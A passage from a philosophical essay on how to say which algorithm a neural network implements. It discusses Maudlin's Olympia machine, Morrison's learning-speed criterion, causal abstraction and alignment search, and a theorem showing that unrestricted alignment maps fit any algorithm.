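Chalmers says that most systems implement several machines, as when a computer runs two programs at once, and that an observer may choose which description to use. He denies that *every* system implements *every* machine. For example, if we take C and D as the components of the network with those units, the network computes those two values and averages them. If we allow overlapping components, it also computes x + y and z and adds them. Neither description is arbitrary, and a researcher could refute either by experiment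 if it were false. Dispositions can therefore make claims about implementation objective without making any of them the only correct one.

### Machinery that does nothing

If dispositions settle what a system computes, then a part that does nothing during a computation can help determine which computation it is. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) describes a machine that shows how odd this is. Maudlin uses it to argue against the theory that running the right program is enough to be conscious, but the machine is relevant to implementation of any kind.

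He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs some complicated program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. For one particular starting arrangement of the water, we can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. We then rearrange the troughs in the order of the visits. (If Klara visits a trough twice, we build a second one and connect the two with a pipe.)

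Now we build a second machine, Olympia, with an arm that moves along the row from left to right and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara would have. The arm does this regardless of what is in the troughs, so on its own it hardly computes anything. To fix this, we put a float in each trough and chain it to its own copy of Klara. Each copy is frozen in the state Klara would be in at that step, with a block of wood holding its gears apart. If a trough contains something unexpected, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops, and the copy takes over.

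Olympia now does what the program requires for every possible arrangement of the water, so by the dispositional standard it runs the program. But on the original arrangement, no float moves, every chain stays slack, and the machine does nothing except pass an arm along a row of troughs.

Suppose someone then slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching anything. If a chain pulled out a block, the gears would now jam. Olympia has lost the right dispositions and no longer runs the program, although exactly the same events take place as in the original arrangement. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. On the day they become weak enough to break if pulled, Olympia stops running the program, though nothing else about its behaviour changes.

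Maudlin thinks it absurd that an untouched piece of metal could make the difference between having a toothache and not having one. He assumes that what a person experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, and concludes that running a program cannot be enough for consciousness. He argues similarly that if two recordings of a brain showed the same neurons firing in the same pattern, we would infer the same experience, even if someone had cut an unused connection after the first recording.

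None of this refutes the view that dispositions settle what a system computes. Maudlin uses that view as a premise, since otherwise the piece of metal would not affect which program Olympia runs. Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin presupposes that conditions about what would happen are enough to stop arguments like Putnam's. Maudlin shows that the view has an awkward consequence: changing parts that play no role in a run can change what the system computes in that run. He gives the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, but what would happen on a different shot has changed.

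For computation, this consequence seems acceptable. Whether a bridge can carry a lorry depends on bolts that are under no strain today, and that isn't mysterious. Maudlin agrees that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than a toothache does. But he is still uneasy, because solving a problem is an event. It would be odd if putting metal in gears that Olympia wasn't using changed whether it solved the problem intelligently. The idle machinery does seem irrelevant to what *produced* an output.

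Several replies try to separate what happens during a computation from what a system could do. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia does not compute, because in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what happens. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations. Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008) proposes that computing activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing. On this view, a system does not need extra machinery for other inputs, and it can implement a program on some inputs but not on others. By this standard, a calculator with a broken 7 key still adds when someone types 2 + 3.

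### Units that are silent on an input

Most networks contain something like Olympia's idle copies. A common type of unit outputs 0 whenever the sum it receives is negative. Two such units, P and N, are enough to compute the absolute value of a number x. P outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, N outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs P + N. On the input 3, P is 3 and N is 0. On the input −3, P is 0 and N is 3, so the network outputs 3 in both cases.

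If we delete N, the remaining activations and the output stay the same on the input 3. But the network no longer computes absolute values, because it now turns every negative number into 0. On Chalmers's account, the algorithm it implements has changed, even while it processes 3. Someone who shares Maudlin's concern for what produced the output could say that only P explains why the network output 3.

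These two answers are compatible, because N helps explain an ability but not this one output. Klein's approach suggests that we can state both by saying that the damaged network still implements the absolute value algorithm for positive numbers but not for negative ones. A claim about implementation should then always include a range of inputs, as claims about circuits usually do when they name a task.

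However, more algorithms fit the network's behavior when the range of inputs is narrower. For positive numbers, the damaged network also implements "copy the number" and "replace negative numbers with 0". Only negative inputs can distinguish the three algorithms, and the network's outputs for those inputs are wrong under two of them. A researcher who studies a circuit on one type of sentence has the same problem. The components that are idle on those sentences are often the ones the researcher would need to examine to tell which of several algorithms the network follows in general.

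Whether a component is idle can also depend on the kind of ablation. Setting N to zero on the input 3 changes nothing, but setting it to its average over the inputs 3 and −3, which is 1.5, raises the output to 4.5. N adds nothing to the output, but the output is correct only because N is zero. Parameter decomposition still counts an idle mechanism as part of the network because it matters on other inputs.

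The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a harder case, and they resemble Olympia's frozen copies. Wang and colleagues included them among the 26 heads of the circuit. But Olympia's copies start up when the input is different, whereas the backups were revealed only when researchers deliberately damaged the network. Chalmers's conditionals apply to a state however the system comes to be in it, so damage counts, and the backups help determine which algorithm the network implements. If we only care about what the network would do with other sentences, we may be able to leave the backups out. Facts about dispositions cannot decide between the circuit with the backups and the circuit without them, because the two rules differ over which dispositions matter.

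### What the network would learn next

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, considers the hard case of distinguishing a network that computes 2x + 2 from one that computes 2(x + 1). He is dissatisfied with both of the usual standards. One is whether parts of the network correspond to the steps of the algorithm, but nobody has found such parts in the vast majority of networks, and they may not exist. The other is based only on inputs and outputs, including new inputs, so it cannot distinguish the two formulas. Morrison proposes considering a further kind of disposition, which is how quickly the network would learn to compute something else.

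Suppose a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, or it might simply have memorised four answers. We now train it further on one of two new functions. The function 4x + 2 gives 6, 10, 14 and 18, while 4x + 4 gives 8, 12, 16 and 20. (Morrison's printed table has 18 as the last of these, which must be a slip, since 4 × 4 + 4 is 20.)

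If the network computes 2x + 2, it can reach 4x + 2 with one change, by multiplying by 4 instead of 2. To reach 4x + 4, it must also change what it adds. If it computes 2(x + 1), changing the multiplier is enough to reach 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), but 4x + 2 equals 4(x + ½) and needs two changes. A network that has memorised its answers must change all four of them to reach either function.

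| What the network does now | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

Morrison assumes that fewer changes mean faster learning. He compares an algorithm's parameters to knobs that training must turn, although in a real network each parameter is the combined effect of many weights and is hard to find. By his definition, a network implements an algorithm in virtue of how quickly it learns such alternatives.

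To illustrate this, Morrison trained two small networks on 2x + 2. Each had one input unit, three middle layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. They differed only in their random starting weights. Once each had nearly learned the task, he trained it further on six other functions. The first network was faster at 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, and the second was faster at 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. Morrison concludes that the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

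The result is appealing because the two networks had learned the same task and ordinary tests of their outputs would hardly distinguish them. But the second network's behavior has another possible explanation. On the inputs 1 to 4, a network that computes 2x + 2 perfectly starts with an average squared error of 30 on the function 4x + 2, and of 54 on 4x + 4. It may learn 4x + 2 sooner just because it starts closer to it. The first network is better evidence because it learned the more distant function faster. Two networks are also a very small sample, though Morrison mentions further work on other tasks, including image classifiers.

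On Morrison's definition, the algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and training data. He acknowledges that this is surprising. He thinks it is less objectionable than it first appears, but a small example makes the problem look quite serious.

Suppose a network stores the numbers 2 and 1, adds the second to x, and multiplies the result by the first, so that it computes 2(x + 1). If its learning rule changes the stored numbers separately, the network can reach 4x + 4 with one change, by turning the 2 into a 4, but it needs two changes to reach 4x + 2. A different rule might adjust the second number whenever it changes the first, to keep their product the same. Turning the 2 into a 4 then also turns the 1 into ½, and the network computes 4(x + ½), or 4x + 2. Under this rule, the network reaches 4x + 2 with one change and needs two to reach 4x + 4.

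By Morrison's definition, the network implements 2(x + 1) under the first rule and 2x + 2 under the second. Yet its weights are the same in both cases, and so is its response to every input and every intervention. (The usual rule, gradient descent, adjusts all the weights a little at each step, so even the idea of "one change" is a simplification.)

This might be acceptable for an animal, because a brain has its own way of learning, which we could count as part of the system. A language model with fixed weights has no learning method of its own. Its developers trained it with one method, and someone else may fine-tune it with another. If the algorithm depends on the choice of method, the network alone doesn't determine the algorithm. Learning speed seems a good guide to what a network will pick up easily, which is useful to know. It's less convincing as an account of what the network is doing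 now, because the network that stores 2 and 1 adds before it multiplies, regardless of how it might be trained later.

A fixed learning rule would not leave only one algorithm either. An algorithm that adds 2, subtracts 1 and then doubles needs one change to reach 4x + 4 and two to reach 4x + 2, just as 2(x + 1) does. Counting changes cannot distinguish these two algorithms on any of Morrison's six functions, although one has an intermediate step that the other lacks.

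## The view that matching interventions are enough for implementation

Chalmers requires each part of an algorithm to have its own region in the physical system, which seems too strict for networks that represent several quantities in the same units. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep his idea that a system implements an algorithm by having the same causal structure, but they let researchers redescribe a network in new variables before looking for that structure. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if the redescribed network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Several algorithms can pass this test for one network, and Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network then implements all of them. They do not think all of these descriptions explain the network.

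### Algorithms and networks as causal models

The main example is a task psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. A diamond with a square and two smiling faces get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

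Each of the four inputs is 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm sets a variable B1 to 1 if the first two inputs are equal and to 0 if they are not. It sets B2 in the same way for the last two inputs, then outputs "yes" if B1 equals B2.

This algorithm is a *causal model*: a set of variables, the values each can take, and a function that calculates each variable's value from those of other variables. A neural network is also a causal model, with its units as the variables. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, for example by fixing B2 at 1 whatever the inputs are.

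An *exact transformation* connects a detailed model L, such as a network, to a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. It has two parts. The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and the function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. If L[i] is the model L after the intervention i, and Run gives the values that all the variables then take, the requirement is that

τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)])

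for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we must get the same answer both ways.

A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units in the network. A rule maps each group's activations to a value of its variable. The groups cannot overlap, though some units may belong to none of them.

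### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the weights of a small network that follows the algorithm. It has four inputs, two middle layers of four units each, and one output unit. Each non-input unit outputs 0 if the sum it receives is negative.

In the first middle layer, one unit subtracts the second input from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Negative results become 0 at every unit, so the sum of these two units, p, is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it doesn't. The other two units do the same for the second pair, giving q. The units of the second middle layer compute p − q, q − p, p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these results, then subtracts 0.99p and 0.99q. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

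| Input | p | q | Output with −0.99 | Output with +0.99 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (yes) | 1.98 (no) | yes |

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake, because it gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger network for the same task, with a formula that subtracts both terms.

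With the corrected weights, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first middle layer and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two units of that layer, and no variable in the algorithm corresponds to the second middle layer.

We can test this with an interchange intervention. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first two units are both 0. On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), they are 1 and 0. If we copy the source values into the base run, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, which means "no". The algorithm also outputs "no", because B1 changes to 0 while B2 stays at 1.

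There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for this swap. The network matches the algorithm in all 256 cases, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. With the printed weights, the network would fail to match the algorithm whenever both pairs counted as different after the swap. That happens in 64 cases, so the accuracy would be 75%.

The match is perfect only for activations that some input produces. Suppose we set the first two units to 5 by hand and leave the other two at 0. The first two are equal, so B1 should be 1 and the answer should be "yes". But p is now 10, the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network's answer is "no". The definition permits this mismatch because the rule for B1 can be undefined on values that never occur.

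### Choosing new variables

Training rarely produces a network as tidy as this one. A *translation* redescribes a network's state in new variables that can always be converted back to the old ones. For example, we can describe the middle layer of the adding network by x + y and z instead of by units C and D. Each quantity then has its own variable, and "add x and y, then add z" becomes a constructive abstraction. This removes the difficulty with Chalmers's rule about separate regions.

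Changing one of the new variables usually requires changing several units together, as with C and D. *Causal Abstraction* proves that every translation is an exact transformation, so every intervention on the new variables corresponds to one on the original network.

An algorithm is an *abstraction after translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of implementation. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no restrictions on translations, almost any network implements every algorithm for its task, so the choice of which translations to permit matters a lot.

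### Learning an alignment map

Nobody knows in advance which translation will suit a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns a translation, called an alignment map, from examples.

They illustrate the idea with a network that outputs "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two middle units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "yes" if the units add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1).

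Suppose we want to change the first input's value in the middle layer from 0 to 1. If we copy the first unit from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the units add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "no", although both values should now be 1. If we instead rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees first, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and copying the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). When we rotate that forward again, the units add up to 1.88 and the network outputs "yes". So the network keeps the two values separate, but spreads each across both units.

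In a trained network, the right rotation is unknown and the layer may have hundreds of dimensions. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and apply the current rotation to both activation vectors.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
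4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same replacement, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. Researchers then score the finished rotation by its interchange intervention accuracy. (Searching only for rotations is a real restriction. No rotation fits the network with units C and D exactly, because x + y and z lie along directions that are not at right angles.)

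Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks on the same-or-different task, with random vectors as the objects. For the algorithm that compares each pair, the best alignments in the first middle layer reached an accuracy of 99% to 100%, where guessing would give about 50%. When they assigned whole units to variables, the best accuracy was 73%. They also tried an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step. This algorithm also solves the task, but its alignment accuracy stayed close to 50%.

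This is good evidence that interventions can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers, at least when the alignment map must be a rotation. The figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same pairs used to train the map.

An alignment with perfect accuracy can also be misleading about what a network represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car", because a taxi is a car. They found an alignment with 100% accuracy for a variable that records the relation between the two words. But when they searched within the dimensions aligned with that variable, they found separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The model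 apparently represented both words there but had not yet compared them. The first search could not distinguish these cases, because copying both words has the same effect as copying the relation between them. The same check on the same-or-different networks found no separate representations of the objects, which suggests that those networks do store the comparison.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, which perform no better than chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the middle layer was far larger than the input. High accuracy in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence than the same accuracy in a narrow one.

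### A circuit that goes straight to the answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same-or-different task, with two inner units, here called U and V. U compares the first pair, as B1 does. V takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step, and the output copies V. No unit records whether the second pair matches.

Yet we can translate this circuit into the first algorithm. Let B1 be U, and let B2 be 1 if U and V are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the answer is "no", so U and V are both 0. B2 is therefore 1, which is correct, since the second pair matches. The translation works on every input because the result for one pair and the final answer together determine the result for the other pair.

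Interventions can also be translated, but the translated versions are more complicated. To set B1 to 1, we have to fix U at 1 and give V a new function that checks only whether the last two inputs are equal. To set B2 to 1, we have to make V copy U. These operations still behave like changes to separate variables, because we can change B1 and B2 in either order with the same result, and a later change to B1 overrides an earlier one.

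Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore accept that the second circuit implements the first algorithm. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's theory that a causal explanation identifies what would make a difference to an outcome. By this standard, the algorithm is a good guide to controlling the circuit because it correctly predicts the effect of every translated intervention.

Still, it seems odd to say that the second circuit compares the second pair. Nothing in the circuit uses U, so we could delete U, or replace its value with one from another run, without changing the output. We get the result for the second pair only by working it out from U and V ourselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the intuition that this is not a real implementation, but they think it comes from our views about good explanations.

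### When an implementation explains

Geiger, Harding and Icard think it would be hard to ask for more than abstraction after translation if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time. But researchers almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training. The task also usually has vague boundaries.

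Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she follows the first algorithm, Geiger, Harding and Icard would expect her to do it with shapes and arrows as soon as she can tell up from down, because she can compare arrows the same way she compares faces.

The example also has to assume that the arrows need new codes. Both circuits compute the same function, so a child with the second circuit would also succeed if she treated up and down as the old 0 and 1. With new codes, a child with the first circuit has four new cases to learn, one for each possible pair of arrows. A child with the second circuit has 16, because she has to learn the answer for each pair of arrows combined with each of the four possible pairs of shapes.

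So both circuits implement the algorithm, but we can use it to predict what the first circuit will do next much more reliably than what the second will do. On this view, a network can implement several algorithms, and we choose among them according to what we want to explain. Morrison makes future learning part of the definition of implementation. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, changing the training method can affect which description is most useful, but not which descriptions are true.

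A less accurate description of a network is sometimes more useful. Suppose a network follows the first algorithm except on one input, where it makes a mistake. An algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because preferring simple algorithms as a rule probably leads to better predictions. They cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions.

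In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict when Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, will answer correctly on altered versions of five tasks. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and one alteration changes the currency.

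The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find the important variables on ordinary questions. For each new question, they copied a variable's value from the model's run on that question into runs on questions it had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm requires. The more often the outputs changed as required, the more confidently the researchers predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly.

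This method did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. With changed currencies, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's confidence. On the indirect object task with names from another language, the figures were 99.7% and 77%.

Huang and colleagues also found that alignments with higher interchange intervention accuracy were usually better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but not as the accuracy approached 100%. Some alignments in early layers had very high accuracy but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes the values in those alignments equally easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction to choose between alignments with similar accuracy.

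That would improve on interventions alone. But these alignments all place the same algorithm in different parts of the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether we can use prediction to choose between different algorithms. It also involved no further training, so the claim about learning remains largely untested.

### Whether an explanation that works is enough

Méloux and colleagues, who found many incompatible explanations for the same small networks, consider the possibility that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation predicts what a network will do or lets people control it. On this pragmatic view, any description that serves a given purpose is enough, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard look for the best one for that purpose. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit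 different underlying things but make the same predictions.

Méloux and colleagues take their example from interpretability, a dispute about distributed alignment search. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap along a learned direction might work by activating a dormant pathway, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once everyone says what they want an explanation for.

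A small example suggests that the problem is not so easy to solve. Suppose a network scores positive reviews as 1 and negative reviews as 0. Unit R holds this score. Unit S holds a copy that no later unit uses, and unit T is always 0. The output is R + 2T, which equals R because T is 0.

Suppose we swap the activations along the direction halfway between S and T from a positive review into a negative one. S and T both go from 0 to ½, and the output goes from 0 to 1. The reverse swap sets T to −½, and the output goes from 1 to 0. Every swap has the effect it would have if this direction carried the score to the output, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the score only ever reaches the output through R.

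Someone who only wants to flip the output can use this direction. But the explanation also suggests that deleting S and T would stop the network from telling reviews apart, when deleting them would change nothing. The explanation may also fail on new inputs. If a sarcastic review made S equal to 1 and R equal to 0, the direction would indicate a positive score, but the network would output 0. Predicting that requires knowing about R, so prediction on new inputs may require the right mechanism. This is the strongest objection to the pragmatic view. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the related point that an algorithm is unlikely to predict behaviour on new inputs if the variables we find for it are foreign to how the system works.

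A pragmatist can reply that this is only a practical reason to prefer the explanation that mentions R. The pragmatist says we should use whichever explanation predicts best across the inputs and interventions we care about, and need not claim that it describes the one true mechanism. This position is consistent, but it is stricter than it first seemed, because anyone who wants to predict the effects of unfamiliar inputs, deletions and further training will have to reject many of the same explanations as someone looking for the true mechanism.

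Even then, some rival descriptions would remain. The descriptions 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2, each with its own code for the middle unit, make the same predictions, so a pragmatist can use either. Someone who thinks only one is correct needs a reason to reject the other's code. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity is enough, asking whether we should really dismiss an explanation because it involves one more node than its rival.

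## Which mappings between network and algorithm should count

A translation that reads an activation of x + 1 as 2x seems suspect, but it is hard to say which rule it breaks. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which translations to permit, which could be only linear functions or every invertible function. Putnam's rock example raised the same problem about which groupings of physical states to allow. Researchers will miss algorithms that a network follows if they permit too few translations, and will find algorithms that it doesn't follow if they permit too many.

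### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues worked out what happens when an alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. Their theorem says that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
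3. In every layer, and for each possible answer, some vector of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer as the clear winner.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

An algorithm "fits" here if it matches the network after every interchange intervention, including those that copy values from runs already altered by such interventions. Researchers use this standard in practice.

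The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the inputs are numbered, the layer has two units, and the algorithm has one intermediate variable. The map sends the layer's activations on input 7 to the pair (7, 7), its activations on input 12 to (12, 12), and so on. This is possible because no two inputs produce the same activations. The first number in each pair stands for the algorithm's variable, so if the variable is 1 on input 7, a 7 in that position means 1.

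Suppose we copy the first number from the run on input 12 into the run on input 7. This gives (12, 7), a pair that no input produces, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. If the answer is "no", we choose a vector of activations that makes the rest of the network output "no" and that no other pair uses. We then do the same for every other pair. There are always enough vectors, because any vector that produces a clear "no" is surrounded by a region of others that also do, and even a tiny region contains more points than an infinite list can.

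The algorithm now matches the network perfectly only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the mapping. We could have made a different algorithm match in the same way, by writing in its answers instead.

Chalmers argued that if an object counted as a computer only under a contrived mapping and had separate parts, each part would need to record everything, so the object would have to be larger than the universe. The theorem avoids this problem because it treats activations as exact real numbers, and a single exact real number can encode any record. The network also doesn't have to store the records, since they are part of our description of it.

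The condition that no two inputs share activations matters because, without it, the activations may lack information that the algorithm needs, and no map can supply it, however complicated. In the adding network whose middle units hold x + y and z, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the activations (3, 3). An algorithm that adds y and z first would store 5 for one input and 4 for the other. If we copied that value into a run on (0, 0, 0), the algorithm would output 5 or 4 depending on the source, but the network would have to give the same output for both.

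The networks that researchers study seem to lose very little information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs in every layer. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

### Maps that researchers can learn

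The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on examples, as in distributed alignment search, but replaced the rotation with a neural network whose steps can be reversed exactly. They could make this map more powerful by adding or widening layers.

They began with the same-or-different task, using a network with three middle layers of 16 units that gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. For the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, the accuracy of rotations dropped substantially in the third layer, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly in all three layers. So whether the network appears to keep the two comparisons separate early on and merge them later depends on the choice of map. On a network with random weights, the most powerful map still reached an interchange intervention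 accuracy of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models published at many stages of training, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the indirect object task, they tested an algorithm whose one variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. In untrained models of every size, a non-linear map reached 100%. The largest model begins to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training.

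An untrained model can't do this task, so the ability must have come from the map. The model only had to preserve enough information about the sentence and respond in some way when the map changed its activations. These models don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves the task, which makes the result a stronger objection to relying on accuracy alone.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map was probably too small. Its accuracy on its own training examples exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million. The algorithm's low accuracy therefore may not show that the maps people can learn in practice are limited enough to reject false algorithms.

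The map's task was hard because the trained network records which object came first only in minute differences between activations. In the first layer, the closest inputs that gave the same results for both comparisons were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest inputs that gave different results were 0.011 apart. A map for this algorithm has to magnify differences that the network has almost erased. The failure is therefore evidence about the network, but it does not show that no map of a practical size would work.

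Perhaps we should measure how complicated a map has to be. As the largest Pythia model learned the indirect object task, simpler maps became sufficient, until maps with one or two layers were perfect and linear maps nearly so. We could prefer the algorithm that needs the simplest map. But if one algorithm fits 95% of the time with a simple map and another fits 99% of the time with a complicated one, we need to know how much extra complexity a gain of 4 percentage points justifies.

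Researchers had the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but according to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the debate. They call the corresponding problem for alignment maps the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Restricting the maps requires an assumption about how networks store information, but without a restriction, a good fit is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

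### Whether new inputs expose a false map

A natural reply is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It has a separate entry for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who had seen only some of the pairs could not fill in the rest. If a map captures how a network works, it should also succeed on inputs outside its training data.

Sutter and colleagues report a test that supports this reply. They trained a map for the indirect object task on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find which name occurs twice.

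This is a good reason to require tests on new inputs, but it doesn't settle how new they should be. The maps for untrained models got perfect scores even on examples they had not seen, so ordinary held-out data was not enough to expose them. New names were a harder test. New sentence structures or another language might be harder still, but at some point even a correct map would fail because the network itself behaves differently on those inputs.

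The theorem covers the full list of inputs, including every name, so a perfect map exists for all of them. Testing on new inputs can rule out maps learned from too little data, but it can't rule out that one. To exclude it, we have to count only maps that can be learned from a limited sample. The definition of implementation then depends on the learner's abilities, which is a deeper problem for anyone who thinks implementation is a fact about the network. A pragmatist can accept this dependence more easily than someone looking for the one true mechanism.

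### The case for linear maps

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. They usually justify this by the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that a network stores information in linear subspaces of its activations, such as lines and planes through the origin. The restriction seems reasonable because a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use any quantity that is itself such a sum. An older approach is to match variables to whole units, on the assumption that single units have a special status.

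Geiger, Harding and Icard list many tasks for which researchers have found variables with linear maps, including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and the recall of facts. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. The experiments on Pythia also favour linear maps to some extent. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the powerful non-linear maps did equally well before and after the model learned the task.

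But some networks do store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained by Csordás and colleagues, that repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector records which symbol occurred, and its size records the position. Suppose a network of this kind stores the first symbol at size 10 and the second at size 1, and adds the results. With "a" along one axis and "b" along the other, the four sequences of two symbols are:

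| Sequence | Activations |
|---|---|
| aa | (11, 0) |
| ab | (10, 1) |
| ba | (1, 10) |
| bb | (0, 11) |

All four points lie on one line, in the order shown. A single cut in the middle separates sequences that start with "a" from those that start with "b". But the second symbol alternates between "a" and "b" along the line, so no single cut can separate its two values. The network has stored the second symbol, and a later layer could recover it, but someone who allows only linear maps would not find it as a separate variable.

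Whether language models do this is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer by searching only for linear variables, because that search can't find any other kind. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on its own, so these maps too may have learned part of the task.

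### Dormant pathways

Even if every variable is linear, a linear map may find variables that the network doesn't use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described the best-known way this can happen. It requires two perpendicular directions. The first separates the classes of input but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second would change the output if it varied, but it doesn't separate the classes on ordinary inputs. Swapping values along a direction between them turns differences along the first into changes along the second, which change the output.

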